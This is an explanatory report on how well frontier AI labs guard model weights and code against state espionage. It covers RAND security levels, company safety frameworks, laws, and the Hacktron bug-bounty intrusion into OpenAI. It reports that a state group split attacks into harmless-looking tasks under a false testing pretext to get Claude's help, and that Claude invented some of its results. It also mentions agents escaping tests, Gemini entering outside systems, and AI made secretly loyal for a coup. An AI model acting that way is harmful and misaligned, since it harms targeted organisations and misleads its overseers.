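Foreign competitors can also copy a model's abilities without an intrusion. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that companies in China were using distillation against American models. In distillation, a company collects a model's answers and trains its own model on them. The stages of an APT intrusion don't apply, because the copier can use the same service as any customer. Some would-be intruders apply for jobs instead. *AI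 labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic says that people using false identities have sought employment there.

### Independent layers and shared weaknesses

A state with the right zero-day may get past any single barrier. The usual response is defence in depth, which means placing several barriers between an attacker and the weights. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

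Suppose an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of passing each layer. This figure is an assumption for illustration. If *q* is that chance, *n* is the number of layers and the layers are independent, the chance of passing them all is qⁿ. Now suppose there is also a chance *s* that the system contains one flaw that defeats every layer. The overall chance of success becomes:

s + (1 − s) × qⁿ

| Layers | With no shared flaw | With a 2% chance of a shared flaw |
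|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 9% | 11% |
| 4 (SL4) | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.007% | 2.0% |

Going from four layers to eight makes an attacker more than 100 times less likely to succeed if the layers share no flaw, but if there is a 2 per cent chance of a shared flaw, it only reduces the attacker's chance of success from 2.8 to 2.0 per cent. Halving the chance of a shared flaw to 1 per cent would do more, reducing the attacker's chance to about 1.8 per cent with only four layers. A developer that already has several good layers should therefore look for what they have in common before adding more.

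The signing key in the Storm-0558 case was a weakness of this kind. An engineer may have to log in to the company network, then to the cluster, then to the store of checkpoints, but if all three accept tokens signed with the same key, a thief with that key can get through them all. An administrator who can change every security system is another shared weakness, as is a software library that runs on every machine. Developers can separate the layers by giving the protected network its own login system and administrators and by buying equipment from different suppliers, as the draft SL5 standard requires for encryption devices. But each additional product needs updates and trained staff, and a badly maintained layer may give attackers a new way in.

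Layers can be less independent than they look even if they share no component, because the same attacker faces all of them. If half of all attackers are experts with a 50 per cent chance of passing each layer, and the rest are novices with a 10 per cent chance, the average is 30 per cent. Four independent layers with that pass rate would let through 0.8 per cent of attackers, but here about 3 per cent get through, nearly all of them experts. A developer that wants to stop a state should therefore base its estimates on a state's abilities, not the average attacker's.

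### AI on both sides

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

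The group built a system that divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the operators claimed to be testing defences for real security companies. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted through the data it collected. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as using a flaw to break in or deciding what to steal. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work.

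In one sequence of tasks, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At the upper end of both ranges, one person could supervise 24 such sequences at once. Most of the tools were standard open-source programs. Claude exaggerated and sometimes invented its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so its estimate may leave out human work elsewhere.

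Newer cases are more directly about persistence. The Russian group that attacked hotel Wi-Fi used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware, and to change and rebuild any detected malware until it passed. A new detection rule could once create weeks of work for an espionage group, and Anthropic warns that this kind of automation shifts the burden back to defenders. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with earlier reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for Cozy Bear. If that link is right, Cozy Bear, which steered every SolarWinds intrusion by hand, had automated much of its work about six years later.

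AI may also make zero-days easier to find. Anthropic found Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who were using Claude to look for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. One of their systems produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In their own laboratory, the operators confirmed several flaws in a major security product. An agency that can replace its zero-days this quickly has less reason to save them for its most important targets, so good detection deters it less.

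States and other attackers are becoming harder to tell apart by capability. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. It wanted to get into an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed. RAND's scale ranks attackers partly by the number and skill of the people involved, and its feasibility ratings date from 2024. Five people with capable AI agents may now be able to do things that RAND's experts expected only from a much larger team, so developers should treat the ratings for the lower classes of attacker as out of date.

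The reports don't show that most attackers use AI for every stage of an attack. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious use, 67.3 per cent had used AI to write malware, but only 6.5 per cent, or about 54 accounts, had used it for lateral movement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. These figures cover only accounts that Anthropic caught, and a careful state group might avoid an American company's service. US officials suspect that hackers tied to China used an AI tool called Artex to breach several government agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

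Google has found Chinese hackers running AI on the networks they break into, which helps them stay hidden, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026). But automation can also expose an intruder. The 2025 group's system sent several requests a second at its busiest, far faster than a person could work, and a security team can set an alarm for that speed. The attackers can slow the system down, but then they lose some of the benefit of automation.

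Defenders can use the same models to search their own code for flaws, read logs and investigate alerts. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence from the 2025 campaign. An AI developer has some advantages because it can use its strongest models before anyone else and give them its full source code. It still depends on other companies and volunteers to fix the outside software in its training system.

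Finding more flaws makes a system safer only if somebody fixes them in time. Organisations were often slow to fix flaws even before AI could find them in large numbers. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in an employee's home media software that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Attackers can also study a published fix to work out what the flaw was, and AI speeds that up too. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) from the news site Axios. Some signatories sell AI or security products and stand to gain from the alarm, but the cases in Anthropic's reports support their concern about speed.

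Faster attacks make it riskier to postpone updates until a training run ends. A developer could instead keep spare servers, update them first and swap them in a few at a time when the job restarts from a checkpoint. Large runs already stop often because of hardware faults, so many of these updates would need little extra downtime.

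## How well AI companies are protected today

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, the level on RAND's scale that should stop criminal syndicates and insiders (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Neither had reached SL4 or SL5, the levels meant to stop state-backed attackers. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has examined how well the two developers protect themselves, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

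Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters said it could not verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

Anonymous descriptions of unpublished reviews are weak evidence of a company's exact security level. An outside assessor may overlook a control that the company keeps secret, or give credit for one that staff routinely bypass, so the true level could be higher or lower. "Just below SL3" is also vague, because a developer needs every measure at a level to claim it. A developer that lacks a single device check and a developer that cannot list who has access to its weights would both fall short of SL3.

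Anthropic's own risk report from August 2026 is better evidence about states. As Faisal describes it, the company said its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It treated sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days (several exploited one after another), as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. A company gains little by understating its defences, so this admission is more credible than the anonymous ratings. Anthropic added that no other leading developer had good enough security either, but that claim is weaker because Anthropic cannot inspect its rivals' systems and has an interest in looking no worse than they do.

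Anthropic objects to how RAND reached its rating, but it does not claim to be safe from a determined state attacker.

In an earlier estimate, from May 2025, Thiergart thought most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind. Researchers at some companies still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out from SL2 onward. If both estimates are about right, OpenAI and Anthropic gained at most about one level in 18 months. Attackers got much more capable AI agents over the same period, so a higher level may not have made either company safer.

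### What the companies promise

The large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. The table compares versions from 2025. Later versions may differ, because companies revise these documents often, and Google DeepMind published two versions that year.

| Company and framework | Attackers covered | What the company protects |
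|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Most attackers, including criminals and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically | Weights |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Set by RAND level: SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research | Weights |
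| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No particular class; the framework lists controls instead | Mainly weights |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | No particular class; for the riskiest models, protection as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | The model |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | A "motivated non-state actor" | "Critical model information" |

Anthropic and xAI are the most explicit about which attackers their security is meant to stop, and both exclude any state that specifically targets them. Anthropic adopted its security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. Its models have improved greatly since then, but in August 2026 it still excluded the same attackers.

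Google DeepMind's framework is the only one of the five that uses RAND's levels directly. The levels are recommendations, and the company argued that they would do much less good if only a few developers followed them. A thief who cannot steal one company's model can try a rival with a similar one. Meta's wording lets the company limit protection based on cost, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that Meta has broken its promise.

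All five frameworks concentrate on theft. xAI's "critical model information" could include code and training methods, while the others say little about algorithmic insights.

Anthropic and OpenAI make the clearest commitments to outside checking. Anthropic expects independent specialists to test its defences and review its assumptions about attackers, and OpenAI promises regular third-party audits. Invited auditors can get the inside access that RAND reportedly lacked. But the company chooses and pays them, and if it keeps their findings private, the public has to rely on the company's summary.

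### The Hacktron intrusion

In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, got into OpenAI's internal code, helped by a model from its rival Anthropic. They were working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) covered their work in September.

Researchers took control of the server for OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software called Discourse, through a flaw in how the forum processed images (Bradbury, 2026, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*). A second flaw, in OpenAI's login system, then let them into the ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) accounts of people who had logged in to the forum. Some of those people were employees, and one had connected Codex to the company's private code. The researchers went from the image flaw to the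 code in under 72 hours.

To prove their access without learning anything sensitive, the researchers had the employee's Codex account propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main internal repository. That repository holds much of the code for the company's algorithms and software but no model weights, according to 吕 (2026), in *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库*. They could read some of its files, and they stopped when they realised that sensitive data was within reach. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes Hacktron as writing that the connected accounts could in theory also have exposed Slack messages and emails.

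OpenAI said its review found limited reading of code and of information about private repositories, and some operations to change code, but no wholesale access to its internal code. It fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report and paid a $6,500 bounty. It also cancelled the affected login tokens and reduced what a forum token could do. If the tokens had worked only on the forum from the start, the researchers could not have got beyond it.

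The intrusion is consistent with a rating near SL3, because RAND's scale concerns weights and the researchers did not reach any. But it suggests that OpenAI guarded its code less well. The intrusion took three people three days, or nine person-days, which is less than the several weeks RAND allows a single professional at OC2. A hostile team with the same access could have searched for algorithmic insights or proposed a harmful change disguised as a routine one, although the change would have had to pass OpenAI's review before it affected anything.

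The speed of the attack depended partly on when Anthropic released a new model. The researchers first used a version of Claude Opus 4.8 for approved security specialists, but could not turn the image flaw into a reliable attack. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which helped them produce a working attack overnight. A developer that leaves a flaw unfixed because it seems too hard to exploit may have only until the next model release to fix it.

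Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the security company Gray Swan, said anyone could now break into a company like OpenAI with tools that cost $200 a month, according to *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026). "Anyone" is an overstatement, because this team had experience of attacking such products. One of the three, Mohan Pedhapati, has also co-written *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, an account of a serious flaw in OpenAI's web browser. The case is good evidence that a small expert team can now do this cheaply, but it is little evidence of what a beginner could do.

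OpenAI later carried out a broader security audit. 吕 reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had at one point moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, and that they had found and fixed some serious problems. The reassignment shows how much effort a large company can redirect in an emergency, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether an attacker found those problems first.

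### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

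Under that chapter, each company sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders without state backing, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its model can do. An earlier draft required at least RAND's SL3, but the final text doesn't specify a level.

The words "any other attackers the company expects" could cover foreign intelligence services, since a leading developer could hardly call an attack by one unexpected after the NSA's warning. A policy that excludes the most capable states seems hard to reconcile with that reading. Much depends on how strictly the European Commission interprets the code, and it could accept a goal that a company plans to reach over several years.

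The code exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the exemption also removes a reason to protect that model from tampering, which can still hurt its users.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. It applies most fully to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Because the law penalises broken promises but sets no minimum level of security, it gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less. For example,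 a company that promises to stop only criminals does not break its promise if a state steals its model.

| Rule | Attackers named | Security level named | Duty to report stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Insiders, non-state outsiders, and others the company expects | None | To the EU's AI Office, within five days of learning of the theft |
| California's SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | None | To the state's emergency office, within 15 days, but only if the theft leads to death or injury |

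If a foreign agency copied a model and quietly used it for its own research, it would probably injure nobody, so SB 53's rule on stolen weights would not apply. The EU code would require the company to report the theft, but neither text requires it to tell the public.

Congress has not passed a law that sets a security level for commercial model weights. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models and attached security conditions to some overseas data centres. Four months later, it announced that it was withdrawing the rule. In the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress told the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, covering both theft and tampering. Those requirements can influence developers that want military contracts, but they do not bind those that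 sell only to businesses and consumers.

Federal trade-secret law, which prosecutors used against Linwei Ding, punishes the thief. It also gives the owner an indirect incentive to protect information, which counts as a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. That standard is far lower than the security needed to stop an intelligence service.

### How much security to require

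Rosen and Thiergart want companies to move quickly towards the top levels with government help. According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen told the Financial Times that companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and government expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Thiergart prefers incentives. The government could offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a given level, and its intelligence agencies could test their defences.

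Thiergart argues that, contrary to a common objection, secrecy still matters if China's own models are nearly as good, because a close race makes sabotage more attractive. A rival with equally good models would have little reason to steal weights but a strong reason to corrupt a training run. If AI systems come to do most AI research, progress could speed up so much that a developer whose training runs fail for a few weeks never catches up. The argument depends on this acceleration being very rapid; if progress stays gradual, losing a few weeks would set a developer back, but it could recover.

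Advocates of strong security admit that it has drawbacks. Rosen says companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and restrict what employees can see, and that this could slow the development of their models. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation used in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Official security clearances also take too long, and many technical staff are not US citizens. Thiergart wants new kinds of vetting that would let companies keep those people.

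A simple calculation shows what opponents and supporters need to estimate. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a foreign rival, and a theft would wipe out its lead. If stronger security slows its research by 20 per cent for a year, it loses 2.4 months of progress. Measured only by the expected lead, the security is worth the delay if it cuts the chance of theft by more than:

2.4 ÷ 6 = 40 percentage points

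If the slowdown is only 10 per cent, the threshold falls to 20 points. These figures are assumptions, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of either the slowdown or the chance of theft. The calculation also leaves out harm to third parties. A stolen model might help someone build a weapon, which would hurt many people outside the company. That risk is a good reason for the law to require more security than a company would choose.

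If only one company pays for strong security, it falls behind its competitors, and a thief can still steal from one of them. A legal minimum for security would reduce this problem among the developers it covers, but it would favour the largest, which can best afford secure buildings and a big security staff. It would also do little about models that companies release for anyone to download.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, especially if only that group had access to the strongest systems or had secretly made those systems loyal to it. Letting only a few people into a training system, and forbidding them to discuss their work, would make such a plan easier to hide. Government involvement might add supervision, but it might also bring in officials with their own ambitions.

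Two-person approval and tamper-resistant logs also restrain a chief executive, as long as the executive cannot switch them off. Compartments and bans on publication weaken that restraint, because fewer people can notice wrongdoing. A developer can therefore secure its weights and still publish test results and admit outside inspectors. Training methods are harder to keep secret from inspectors, who often need to know how a company trained a model to judge whether it is safe.

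Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the industry, argues in Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) that AI companies handle technology central to defence without the security and oversight expected of defence contractors. Some of the companies might not want that oversight. On this view, a company that received government help with security would also have to accept more public accountability.

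### What outsiders cannot know

No leading developer is publicly known to have lost the weights of a closed model to a state. For the public to learn of such a theft, somebody has to detect it and then disclose it. Suppose each of those steps happens half the time. The public would then hear of one theft in four, and the chance of hearing about none of four thefts would be:

0.75⁴ ≈ 32 per cent

The rates are invented, and a skilled intelligence service would probably stay hidden more than half the time. The lack of publicly reported thefts is therefore only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

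Companies sometimes don't disclose security breaches. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details about its technology. OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, according to Fortune (2024). Business Insider's *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024) says the company chose not to disclose the breach publicly. SB 53 would not have changed this, since the breach is not known to have involved weights or injured anyone.

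The AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026 are a more recent example. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed such incidents, the Californian broadcaster KQED cautioned that the silence of other developers, including Google DeepMind, did not mean they had none to report, and noted that no rule in force required public disclosure. In September, Google announced that its Gemini model had entered three outside companies' systems during a test. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, concluded that nobody could expect companies to come forward voluntarily. Google had told the affected organisations and the federal authorities, but the public found out later than it could have.

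A company may have a legitimate reason to delay disclosing a break-in. Publishing the details before fixing the flaw would help other attackers, and investigators may want to watch the intruder in secret. These reasons justify withholding the method for a while, but they rarely justify concealing the break-in itself for more than a year.

In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule covers Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not private developers such as OpenAI. The company also makes the first judgement of whether an incident is material, and the loss of a research document may look minor to investors even if it would save a foreign laboratory a year of work.

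An independent auditor with full inside access could publish a company's security level and which attackers it protects against without revealing how the defences work. This would answer Anthropic's complaint about assessors who never saw its systems, and it would let the public compare companies on the same terms. But the auditor would depend on the company's logs and staff to learn about past break-ins, so the auditor could easily miss any intruder the company had missed.
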